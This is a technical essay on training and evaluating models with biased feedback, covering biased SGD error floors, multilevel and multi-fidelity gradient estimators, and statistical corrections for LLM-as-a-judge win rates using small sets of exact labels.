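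When ζ is zero, training still converges, though more slowly. Engineers rely on this when they split training across many machines and transmit only the k largest of a gradient's d entries. Omitting the rest introduces a bias that shrinks with the gradient, with m at most (d − k)/d. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) notes that this method often works better in practice than transmitting k entries at random, which is unbiased.

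Random label flips belong to the same harmless class. Flips at rate ε multiply the win rate's distance from one half by J = 1 − 2ε, so they multiply the win rate's gradient by the same factor. The updates are too short but point in the right direction. The bias has m = 4ε², which is 0.16 at 20% flips, and no constant part.

A judge that favors long answers, by contrast, pushes training past the policy with the highest true quality. The gradient of quality is zero there, but the judge still rewards extra words, so answers get longer until the quality lost by adding one more word equals the judge's bonus for it.

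In some problems nothing cancels the bias. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that is curved near zero and equals |x| beyond 1, so its slope never exceeds 1. Suppose every measured gradient is too low by 2. To the right of 1, the true slope is +1 but the measured slope is −1, so each update moves x further to the right and the true loss grows without limit at any step size. This loss is convex and smooth, so neither property prevents divergence when the bias is larger than the steepest slope that opposes it.

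Theorems about biased SGD can look contradictory because they assume different things about the bias. Demidovich and colleagues compare eight earlier assumptions and propose a ninth that is weaker than all of them. Its main requirement is

$$\langle \nabla f(x),\, \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \rangle \;\ge\; q\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 - c$$

for constants q > 0 and c ≥ 0. The left side is positive when the average update points downhill. A second requirement limits the average squared size of g, and together the two give a floor of c/q on the squared gradient. When they translate Ajalloeian and Stich's assumption into these terms, q is (1 − m)/2 and c is ζ²/2, so the floor is again ζ²/(1 − m).

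Six of the eight earlier assumptions have c = 0 after translation. Theorems based on any of these six can show that the bias leaves no floor, but only because the assumption rules out persistent bias. They therefore don't cover a judge that consistently favors longer responses.

The ninth assumption also admits some harmless judges that a limit on the size of the bias would exclude. If a judge triples every reward gap, the measured gradient is 3∇f and the bias is 2∇f. That gives m = 4, above Ajalloeian and Stich's limit of 1. Yet the updates still point in the right direction, and a developer can correct them by dividing the step size by three. For the same reason, the fraction of labels a judge gets wrong is a poor guide to the floor, which depends on how much of the judge's error remains in the measured gradient after the true gradient has vanished.

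### When more money buys a more accurate judge

So far we have assumed that the judge's bias is constant, but a developer can often lower it by using more computation per label, for example by running more software tests or simulating more steps. In *On the Bias-Variance-Cost Tradeoff of Stochastic Optimization*, Hu, Chen and He (2021) study the general problem, where low-bias gradients are available but take more computation. A developer then has to decide how accurate the gradients should be at each point in training.

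Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles*, derive bounds on the bias in two cases. In the first, the gradient depends on an inner average estimated from samples. The bound falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples. The second is a reinforcement learning problem that never ends, so the developer has to cut each simulated run short, and the bound falls roughly exponentially with the length of the run. If each step counts for 90% as much as the step before it, extending runs from 50 to 100 steps cuts the bound by a factor of about 107.

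The method starts with biased gradients that take little work to obtain, and lowers the bias as the measured gradient shrinks. Far from the optimum the true gradient is large, so a moderate bias changes the update by only a small fraction. In the quadratic example with η = 0.1, a parameter that starts 10 units from the optimum needs 44 noise-free exact updates to get within 0.1. If a judge with a bias of 0.3 first brings it to within about 0.3, 11 exact updates are enough. In the worst case, the method takes as much work, up to constant factors, as keeping the bias low throughout. It saves work early in training, when the theory allows a much cruder gradient than a fixed setting would.

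#### The multilevel estimator

Multilevel Monte Carlo combines cheap and expensive measurements at every step. It starts from an identity. If A₀, A₁, …, A_K are measurements of increasing accuracy, then

$$A_K = A_0 + (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1) + \dots + (A_K - A_{K-1})$$

The measurement that takes the least compute is made every time, but each difference is computed only with some probability p. Dividing each computed difference by its p compensates for the times it is skipped, so the average of the sum is exactly A_K.

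Suppose three judges cost 1, 8 and 64 cents and would score an answer 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The developer always runs the first. A quarter of the time, they also compute the second score minus the first, −0.10, and add four times that, −0.40, to the first judge's score. One time in twenty, they compute the third score minus the second, −0.05, and add twenty times that, −1.00. The average result is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45, the score of the most expensive judge. The average cost is 6.5 cents, about a tenth of that judge's price.

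The saving increases variance. A single estimate in this example has a standard deviation of 0.28 around 0.45, while the third judge would give 0.45 every time. SGD can tolerate this variance because it averages over many updates. The method works best when successive judges nearly agree, since a rarely sampled difference is multiplied by a large number.

Hu, Wang and colleagues analyze several estimators of this kind in *Multi-level Monte-Carlo Gradient Methods for Stochastic Optimization with Biased Oracles* (2024). They assume that from each level to the next, the bias falls by one constant factor and the computation required rises by another. How much randomization can help depends on how these two factors compare.

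#### How cost grows with accuracy

*Convex Optimization Is Free When Accuracy Is Expensive* (Paing and Jacot, 2026) uses one number, γ, to describe how the computation needed for a gradient grows as its error shrinks. Halving the error multiplies the computation by 2^γ. Ordinary sampling has γ = 2, because halving a standard error takes four times as many samples.

At level k, the difference between neighboring levels is about 2^−k in size. Including this difference with probability p_k adds about 4^−k/p_k to the variance and p_k·2^(γk) to the compute. The best probabilities minimize the product of total variance and total compute, which makes p_k proportional to 2^−(1+γ/2)k. With γ = 3, each level takes 8 times as much compute as the one below it, and the estimator includes it about 5.7 times less often.

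When γ is below 2, the developer can remove the bias entirely with a finite average amount of computation. *Quantum Speedups for Sampling and Non-convex Optimization with Stochastic Oracles* (2025) does this for a quantum gradient estimator with γ = 1. The method draws a level J at random, with each level half as likely as the one below it, and adds 2^J times the difference at that level to a starting estimate that takes little computation. The resulting estimate is unbiased and, apart from logarithmic factors, takes about as much computation as one biased estimate of similar precision. Paing and Jacot note that when γ is above 2, no choice of probabilities removes the bias while keeping both the variance and the average computation finite. They stop at some finest level and accept the small remaining bias δ.

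For a convex loss, their bound on the excess loss after T updates has three terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac{d_0^2}{\eta T}}_{\text{horizon}} \;+\; \underbrace{4\,\delta\, d_0}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\sigma^2 + 2\delta^2)}_{\text{noise}}$$

where d₀ is the starting distance from the optimum. The horizon term is the error from stopping too soon. To bring the total down to ε, each term has to be of order ε. That requires about 1/(ηε) updates, a bias of about ε, and a noise variance of about ε/η. When γ exceeds 2, one multilevel gradient costs about δ^(2−γ)/σ², which is ηε^(1−γ) at these settings. Multiplying by the number of updates gives a total cost of about ε^−γ, and the step size cancels.

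This is the same order as the computation needed to measure the gradient *once* to accuracy ε. If a developer measures it that accurately at every update and uses the largest safe step size, training takes about 1/ε updates, and the total computation is of order ε^−(γ+1). With γ = 3, a tenfold tighter target multiplies the computation by 1,000 for the multilevel method and by 10,000 for the fixed-accuracy method.

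Randomization helps less for losses with a minimum curvature, such as the quadratic example. Both methods then require about ε^−γ/2 work, and randomization reduces this only by a factor that depends on how much the curvature varies between directions.

Paing and Jacot tested the theory on a least-squares problem with 131,072 features, in which the levels used the 1, 8, 64 or 512 most important features. They designed the problem so that γ was 3. The compute needed to reach a loss of ε grew as ε^−2.76 with the multilevel gradient and as ε^−3.44 with the best fixed level. At the lowest target loss that both methods reached, the fixed level needed 10.9 times as much compute as the multilevel gradient. At higher target losses the fixed level needed less compute, because there was nothing for the multilevel method's extra computation to correct. A standard solver would beat both methods on this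 problem, but Paing and Jacot chose it because they could calculate its γ.

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on ε^−γ for every convex problem of this kind. The proof uses two losses that tilt slightly in opposite directions. Every measurement coarser than the tilt gives the same result for both, so an algorithm that uses only coarse measurements cannot determine which way to move, however many it takes. The argument also applies to preference labels. If a judge would return the same verdicts whether users liked long answers or short ones, no number of its verdicts can show which users prefer, and some of the feedback has to come from a source that can distinguish the two cases.

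### Multi-fidelity policy gradients

Robotics researchers face the same choice between scarce accurate data and plentiful approximate data. Running a real robot is slow, and simulators are fast but get friction, contact and timing wrong. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) uses the simulator only to reduce the noise in gradients from the target environment. It treats the simulated result as a control variate, a quickly computed quantity whose known average can make a slower estimate more precise.

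The method first runs the policy a few times in the target environment. It then repeats each run in the simulator from the same starting state, using the same random numbers to choose actions, so that the two runs tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Many further simulated runs establish the simulator's average, μ_low. If X_high and X_low are the quantities whose gradients drive the update in a matched pair of runs, the method replaces X_high with

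$$Z = X_{\text{high}} + c\,(X_{\text{low}} - \mu_{\text{low}})$$

If the simulated twin of a run did better than the simulator's average, the real run was probably lucky too, so Z lowers the real run's result. The term in parentheses averages to zero however wrong the simulator is, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed c. The best choice of c multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the paired quantities. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%.

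Because ρ is squared, a strong negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one. Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of every reward in the simulator for a one-legged hopping robot. A policy trained only in that simulator learned to end each episode as fast as possible. The combined method still did substantially better than training on the scarce target data alone.

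They also tested the method on 15 variants of three simulated robots, with gravity or friction altered in the target environment. Each update used 100 samples from the target and up to 100 times as many from the unaltered simulator. On two of the robots, the method significantly outperformed training on target data alone in all eight variants with mild or moderate changes. When gravity or friction was multiplied by five, the correlation and the benefit both nearly vanished. On the third robot, the simulator's data tended to be harmful, and the method roughly matched target-only training under mild and moderate changes. The method's median final score was less than half that of target-only training in one of the 15 variants, compared with five for training on simulator data alone. The method's advantage also shrank as target data increased, and was mostly gone once each update used more than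 500 target samples.

Less cautious methods sometimes gained more. DARC, which adjusts the simulator's rewards to penalize unrealistic transitions and then trains on them directly, beat the control variate in some variants where the simulator was reliable, but it collapsed five times across the 15 variants. A developer who does not know how accurate the approximate feedback is has reason to prefer the control variate, which ignores that feedback's average.

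The original version used REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training robots in large parallel simulations. Simply replacing REINFORCE with PPO failed because the paired runs drifted apart and the researchers had to estimate c from very little data. A wrong c adds noise, and versions without a safeguard *increased* the variance in most iterations, sometimes more than a thousandfold.

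The working version regularly resets the simulated twin to the real run's recorded state. At each update, it checks whether the correlation is distinguishable from zero and whether the correction lowers the variance. If either check fails, it falls back to ordinary PPO on the target data.

On the hardest task, a humanoid walking over rough ground, this version matched PPO trained with 16 times as much target data at each of the three smallest data budgets. It beat PPO trained on target data alone in 14 of 16 combinations of task and budget and was not distinguishably worse in the other two. Liu and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, using four real episodes per update for 80 updates. The success rate rose from 40.0% to 91.7%, compared with 55.0% for PPO trained on the real data alone. Each method had only three training runs, but the worst run with the control variate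 (90%) beat the best run without it (70%).

The resets reintroduce some bias. The simulated twins restart from real states, while the additional simulations that supply μ_low run freely, so their averages can differ and the correction no longer averages exactly to zero. Resetting both groups would remove this bias but make part of the variance impossible to remove. The researchers accepted the bias, and avoiding both drawbacks remains an open problem.

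They also calculate how to divide a budget when simulation isn't free. If a target sample costs w times as much as a simulated one, the best number of simulated samples per target sample is

$$\nu = \sqrt{\,w\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\,}$$

as long as this exceeds 1. With w = 200 and ρ = 0.6, the answer is about 11, and the variance falls by 29% compared with spending the same budget on target samples only. With ρ = 0.9, the answer is about 29 and the variance falls by 75%. If simulation were free, the reductions would be 36% and 81%, so a cheaper source helps much less than a better correlated one. This is the price of removing the bias. Averaging 200 judge labels directly would cut the variance by 99.5% and keep the whole bias.

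### From gradients to language-model policies

Paing and Jacot's cost result assumes a convex loss, and policy training doesn't have one. The simplest possible case already shows this. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and gives the better one with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the log-odds. The better answer's reward is higher by Δ, but the judge misstates this gap by δ. The gradient of the judge's expected reward is

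$$p\,(1-p)\,(\Delta + \delta)$$

Expected reward is an S-shaped function of θ, flat at both ends. A policy that gives the better answer 1% of the time has nearly the same small gradient as one that gives it 99% of the time (0.0099 when Δ = 1 and δ = 0). Both would therefore satisfy a guarantee that the squared gradient falls to 0.0001. Ajalloeian and Stich's bound for general losses and the convergence theorem for multi-fidelity REINFORCE similarly guarantee that training reaches parameters where the true gradient is small, but the policy there can be poor.

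Unlike in the quadratic example, the bias here, p(1 − p)δ, vanishes wherever the true gradient does. Training converges on one answer or the other and doesn't settle in between. If the judge understates the gap by half, training still converges on the better answer, but more slowly, whereas an error that reverses the sign of the gap makes it converge on the worse one.

A KL penalty creates one. In the closed-form solution given earlier, the judge's error moves the log-odds by δ/β, just as a gradient bias moves the parameter by b/μ in the quadratic example. The penalty coefficient β plays the same role as the curvature μ.

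A real policy shares its parameters across millions of prompts, which can reintroduce a constant bias even without a penalty. A change that makes answers longer may help on some prompts and hurt on others. At the best compromise these true effects cancel, but a judge's bonus for length doesn't, because it has the same sign on every prompt. Paing and Jacot leave open whether their savings hold in non-convex problems. The error floor does hold there, since Ajalloeian and Stich prove it without assuming convexity.

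The other obstacle is that multilevel methods need a series of judges that converges on the truth. The multilevel sum equals, on average, the score from the last judge in the series, so it has all of that judge's bias. A growing set of software tests can approach a full check of a program's behavior, and longer simulations approach the full discounted reward. A series that runs from a small language model to a large one may not converge on the truth, because both may favor the same formatting. That shared bias cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, so the multilevel sum reproduces the large model's preferences with less computation. Polling one judge more often also leaves its bias in place.

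Even where larger models are less biased, improving accuracy through scale may take an extremely large amount of compute. Paing and Jacot cite a measured γ of about 18 for language models, which means that halving the error takes about 260,000 times as much compute. That γ was measured for text prediction, so it is at best a rough indication for judges.

Yes-or-no verdicts cause a further difficulty because the theory assumes that the differences between successive levels shrink, while two verdicts either agree or differ by a full unit. Suppose two judges disagree on 10% of answers and the developer runs the more expensive one on one answer in twenty. The reweighted difference is usually zero and occasionally plus or minus 20, which adds about 1.9 to the variance of each label, compared with a variance of 0.25 for an ordinary win-or-loss label near even odds. Judges that report probabilities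 or graded scores avoid much of this problem if their scores get closer at each level.

The control variate needs no such convergence, because its target is the exact feedback. It may also be easier to set up for language models than for robots, since an expert and a judge can score the same answer without anyone resetting a simulator to a recorded state. The judge can then score many more answers from the same policy to estimate the judge's average score. The judge's scores must also correlate with the expert's, which a developer can measure on the answers that both have scored. This correlation can fall as the policy changes during training, which reduces the benefit. For example, a judge that always adds two points for markdown may correlate well with experts when every answer uses markdown, but badly once the policy starts to vary its formatting.

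## Measuring the judge's error with a small exact sample

To use the break-even bias, a developer needs a rough estimate of the judge's bias, which a small exact sample can supply. The developer draws comparisons at random from the current policy's outputs and obtains both an exact label and a judge label for each. Two rates then describe the judge's errors: *sensitivity*, the share of true wins that the judge labels as wins, and *specificity*, the share of true losses that it labels as losses. Youden's index J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

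### Sampling from the policy's own outputs

The comparisons have to come from the policy under evaluation, because a judge can be fairly accurate on one model's answers and nearly useless on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, because dividing by a J near zero magnifies sampling error.

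Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias that comes from borrowing error rates. Let p be the policy's true win rate, s and t the judge's real sensitivity and specificity on its answers, and s₀ and t₀ the borrowed values. With J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1, the corrected win rate is off by

$$\frac{p\,(s - s_0) + (1-p)\,(t_0 - t)}{J_0}$$

Training changes the policy's answers, so error rates measured before training may no longer hold after it. Suppose the new policy's true win rate p is 65%, and the correction uses a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, both measured before training. If the judge's sensitivity on the new policy's answers is actually 0.80 and its specificity is unchanged, the corrected win rate is 60%, which is 5 points too low.

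The developer should also break down the errors by answer length, position, topic and, if several models wrote the answers, source model. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that graded web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser. One judge identified 84% of the successful runs in the shortest third and 18% in the longest, though length may not be the only cause of the difference.

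Breaking down the judge's error by feature uses up labels quickly. If 200 comparisons include 71 true losses, each quarter of the sample by length has about 18 of them, and the standard error of specificity within a quarter is about 9 points. Ameur and colleagues simulated a breakdown into 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. They required at least five successes and five failures in a combination before relying on its error rates. The combinations that met this requirement covered 21% of the evaluated agent's runs with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to check a few features one at a time. The developer can check the effect of position without any exact labels by running the judge on both orders and counting the reversals.

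### Correcting the win rate

Suppose the judge labels 62% of a new policy's comparisons as wins. Some of these are true wins that it recognized and others are losses that it mislabeled, so the observed rate is q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p). Solving for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

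If the judge correctly labels 85 of 100 known wins and 80 of 100 known losses, J is 0.65 and the corrected win rate is 0.42/0.65, or 64.6%.

With N judge labels, m₁ known wins and m₀ known losses, the variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0}\right]$$

The three terms contribute very unequally in this example, assuming 10,000 judge labels:

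| Quantity | Standard error (points) | Change in corrected rate per point of error | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.7 |
| Sensitivity | 3.6 | 0.99 | 3.5 |
| Specificity | 4.0 | 0.54 | 2.2 |

Together they give a standard error of about 4.2 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 exact labels, so even unlimited judge labels would leave it at about 4.2. A random sample of 200 exact labels, without the judge, would give a standard error of 3.4 points. The correction does worse because it uses the exact labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and doesn't use how many of them were wins. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference, covered in the next section, has lower variance on the same data.

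If the estimated error rates are right, the raw figure of 62% is 2.6 points too low, which is less than the standard error of either alternative. But the developer can't rely on the bias being this small, because 200 labels don't rule out one three times as large.

Correction can make good verdicts worse in practice, too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts put six models in the right order in 86% of trials, but this fell to 46% after a correction that used a tenth of the human votes for calibration. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected verdicts gave the right order more often than the raw ones (75% against 61%). Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never gave the right order, but even with the smaller calibration set, its corrected verdicts did so in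 37% of trials.

The same paper works out when corrected verdicts have lower variance than the exact labels alone, assuming unlimited judge labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the policies are evenly matched, both rates must exceed about 85%. By the paper's formula, the requirement rises to 89% at a true win rate of 80%, and to 93% at 90%. None of the seven judges the paper tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

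Noise in human votes makes 85% hard to reach. Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement between people, so a second person would probably fail the test as well.

A developer who only wants to know whether the new policy is better needs less precision. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the target threshold to the judge's scale. In the example, a true win rate of 50% corresponds to an observed rate of 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.50, or 52.5%. The observed 62% is about 3.5 standard errors above that, so the 200 labels are enough to show that the new policy is better, though the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

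### What average agreement hides

The judge in this example agrees with the exact labels 83% of the time. A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.62, has the same agreement rate but would label 75% of comparisons as wins, about 10 points too many. A judge that labeled every comparison a win would agree 65% of the time, and its J would be zero.

Small judges often err toward leniency. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its three best small judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. With this split, a judge that is wrong on 10% of answers overstates the success rate by 2 to 3 points.

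Developers can estimate some measures of agreement with fewer labels. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used 32.5% fewer human labels to estimate a judge's correlation with people. Their method draws 20 random subsets of the data, then asks people to label the one where the judge's correlation with other models is closest to that on the full dataset. But a correlation doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh, and choosing the subset this way no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate.

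### Separating a length preference from quality

If the breakdown shows that the judge prefers long answers, the developer may want to estimate that preference and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that ordinary comparisons from the judge don't contain the information needed to do this. Leaving out position, their model adds a length term to Bradley–Terry:

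$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + c\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here r is an answer's quality, x is its length, and c is the judge's bonus for length. For any δ, adding δx to every r and subtracting δ from c leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The same verdicts could therefore come from a biased judge or from an accurate judge in a task where longer answers are better. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the comparisons contained no evidence about c, and collecting 26 times as many added none.

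Estimating c anyway requires an assumption, usually that length and quality are uncorrelated. Xu and colleagues first tested a case where this is true. They assembled answers from true and false statements, padded some with empty elaboration regardless of quality, and used the judges' comparisons to pick the best five of thirty. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, removing the estimated preference raised the share of the best five answers found from 0.50 to 0.82. Most of the frontier judges found all five without this correction.

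People tend to rate longer summaries higher in SummEval, a set of news summaries, so the correction subtracted real quality along with length. It lowered the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

Exact labels supply the information needed to correct a judge's errors. A correction for length and format, fitted to the correct labels in LLMBar, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58% to 86% on a subset where the worse answer looks attractive. On ordinary pairs, accuracy hardly changed (94% before and 93% after).

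A developer with too few labels to fit a correction can still test whether an assumed correction is safe. Xu and colleagues applied theirs only if the corrected verdicts agreed with a few trusted labels at least as well as the raw verdicts did. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious, and even with 40 trusted labels it withheld the correction in 41% of the trials where length was irrelevant to quality.

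Another option is to show the judge a short and an elaborated version of the same content. The two versions are then equal in quality and the verdicts measure c, but only if elaboration has no value of its own. If users value elaboration, the verdicts measure how strongly the judge responds to it, but not how much of that response is a mistake.

### Which errors a panel of judges averages out

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show which errors do. They consider a benchmark with n questions and m answers per question, where K judges drawn from a panel of K_tot score every answer. The variance of a model's average score is

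$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

The last term comes from the judges' offsets, which are how far each judge's average score is above or below the panel's. It doesn't contain n or m, so adding questions or answers doesn't change it. It falls as more judges take part and reaches zero when the whole panel does.

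Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench and grade one another on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each source of variation contributes to the standard deviation of Llama 3.3 70B's score, with one answer per question. The figures for 800 questions are calculated from the formula.

| Source | One judge, 80 questions | One judge, 800 questions | Five judges in rotation, 80 questions |
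|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Variation between answers | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Judge offsets | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Bias shared by all five judges | not measured | unchanged | unchanged |

In a rotation, each judge scores a fifth of the questions, so the rotation uses the same number of judge calls as a single judge. The offsets accounted for more than 94% of the single-judge variance for all five models. With five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, while the rotation disagreed in 20%.

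A rotation reproduces the panel's average, including any bias that all five judges share, and the variance does not reveal that bias. The judges' offsets also differ between tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support.

Statisticians can estimate raters' error rates without any exact labels if at least three raters err independently. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that panels of language models need outside calibration because this independence can't be assumed. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the dependence between three judges grew. An estimate that also used human labels on a random 10% of runs stayed within 1 point.

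### When only bounds on the error rates are known

Even rough bounds on a judge's error rates limit what the true win rate can be. Suppose a developer is confident that sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.90 and specificity is between 0.75 and 0.85. If the observed win rate is 62%, the correction formula gives a true rate between 57% and 72%, which is a wide range but entirely above 50%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds on the judge's error rates to produce a single estimate. The method finds the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits the exact and judge labels together, while keeping the judge's error rates within intervals calculated from the exact sample. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the exact labels, and narrows as more of them are collected.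 The bounds stop a few unlucky labels from pulling the estimate toward implausible error rates.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best unconstrained methods. Collecting about a tenth more exact labels would have a similar effect. The reduction reached about 30% when Shen and colleagues grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately.

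If the bounds on the judge's error rates exclude the true rates, they cause a bias that a larger sample won't remove. Which bound matters most depends on how common failures are. If 5% of answers are failures, a small mistake in the rate at which the judge flags good answers causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the rate at which it catches bad ones.

### How many labels it takes to detect a break-even bias

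To test whether a judge's bias is below the break-even, the developer can score each verdict as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then subtract the exact score from the judge's. The average difference over a random sample estimates the bias b. By a formula from Chen and colleagues, the variance of one difference is

$$v = p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-t) - b^2$$

which is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias. In the 62% example, v is 0.167. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size b at the usual 5% significance level, the sample needs about 7.85v/b² comparisons.

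With a $10,000 budget and the earlier prices, the break-even bias was about 1.6 points. Detecting a bias of that size in this judge takes about 5,300 exact labels, or $53,000. A larger budget doesn't solve the problem, because the break-even bias shrinks as the budget grows. If the budget can buy n exact labels, the test requires about 31vn of them, or 5.2n for this judge. The test would fit within the budget only if the judge disagreed with the exact labels on about 3% of comparisons or fewer, and it would still use most or all of the money.

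The smaller the exact sample, the larger a bias must be for a test to detect it reliably. For this judge, a test with 1,000 exact labels has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 3.6 points, while a test with 200 has the same chance of detecting a bias of 8 points. If 200 comparisons show the judge's win rate to be 2.6 points too low, the 95% interval for its bias runs from 8.3 points too low to 3.0 points too high. The bias is not significantly different from zero, but the developer should still plan for a bias anywhere in that range.

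## Correcting many judge labels with a few exact ones

Two hundred exact labels can remove a judge's bias from its win rate, whatever the size of that bias, even though they can't show that the bias is below the break-even. The correction increases the win rate's variance by an amount that depends on how closely the judge's labels track the exact ones.

### A control variate for win rates

Let z be 1 when the exact label is a win and 0 when it is a loss, and let ẑ be the judge's label for the same comparison. The judge labels N comparisons. Experts and the judge both label another n, drawn at random from the same policies' answers. The simplest corrected estimate is the judge's average on the large set plus the average exact-minus-judge difference on the small one:

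$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j - \hat z_j)$$

If the judge's bias is b, the first average has an expected value of p + b and the second of −b, so the sum is unbiased. This holds for any judge, even one that picks winners by coin toss. A more flexible version starts from the exact labels and gives the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar z_n + \lambda\,(\bar{\hat z}_N - \bar{\hat z}_n)$$

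The term in parentheses is the judge's win rate on the large set minus its win rate on the small set. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, as with the simulator correction in multi-fidelity policy gradients. Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and λ = 0 ignores the judge.

In the example from the last section, the judge's win rate over 10,000 comparisons is 62%, and the true rate is 64.6%. Suppose the experts label 66% of the 200 shared comparisons as wins and the judge labels 65%. The judge's rate is higher on the shared comparisons than on the 10,000, so the small sample was probably a little too favorable to the new policy. The corrected estimate is 63% with λ = 1 and 64.1% with λ = 0.63.

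To find the best λ, suppose judge labels are unlimited, so that the judge's average on the large set has no random error. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,\hat z) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)\right]$$

This is lowest at λ = Cov(z, ẑ)/Var(ẑ), where it equals

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

with ρ the correlation between the two labels. In the example, the covariance is 0.149 and the judge's variance is 0.236, so the best λ is 0.63 and ρ is about 0.64. The variance falls by 41%, and 200 exact labels do the work of about 340. The standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the exact labels alone and 4.2 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. With λ = 1 it is 2.9.

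Relatively few judge labels are enough to get most of this gain. When the number of judge labels, N, is finite, the formula uses ρ²N/(N + n) in place of ρ². In the example, 2,000 judge labels make the exact sample as informative as 319 exact labels, and 10,000 make it as informative as 334.

The control variate also works with judges for which the Rogan–Gladen formula fails, such as the one in Fiedler's biology test, because it doesn't divide by J. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the estimate approaches the exact average.

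The next table assumes an even match, unlimited judge labels, and errors equally common in both directions. Under these assumptions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Agreement with exact labels | ρ | Worth of 100 exact labels, λ = 1 | Worth of 100 exact labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 63 | 104 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 83 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 125 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 250 | 278 |
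| 95% | 0.90 | 500 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 2,500 | 2,525 |

If the judge agrees with the exact labels less than 75% of the time, a developer who uses λ = 1 would do better to ignore it. Even with the best λ, the judge must agree about 97% of the time to increase the effective number of exact labels tenfold.

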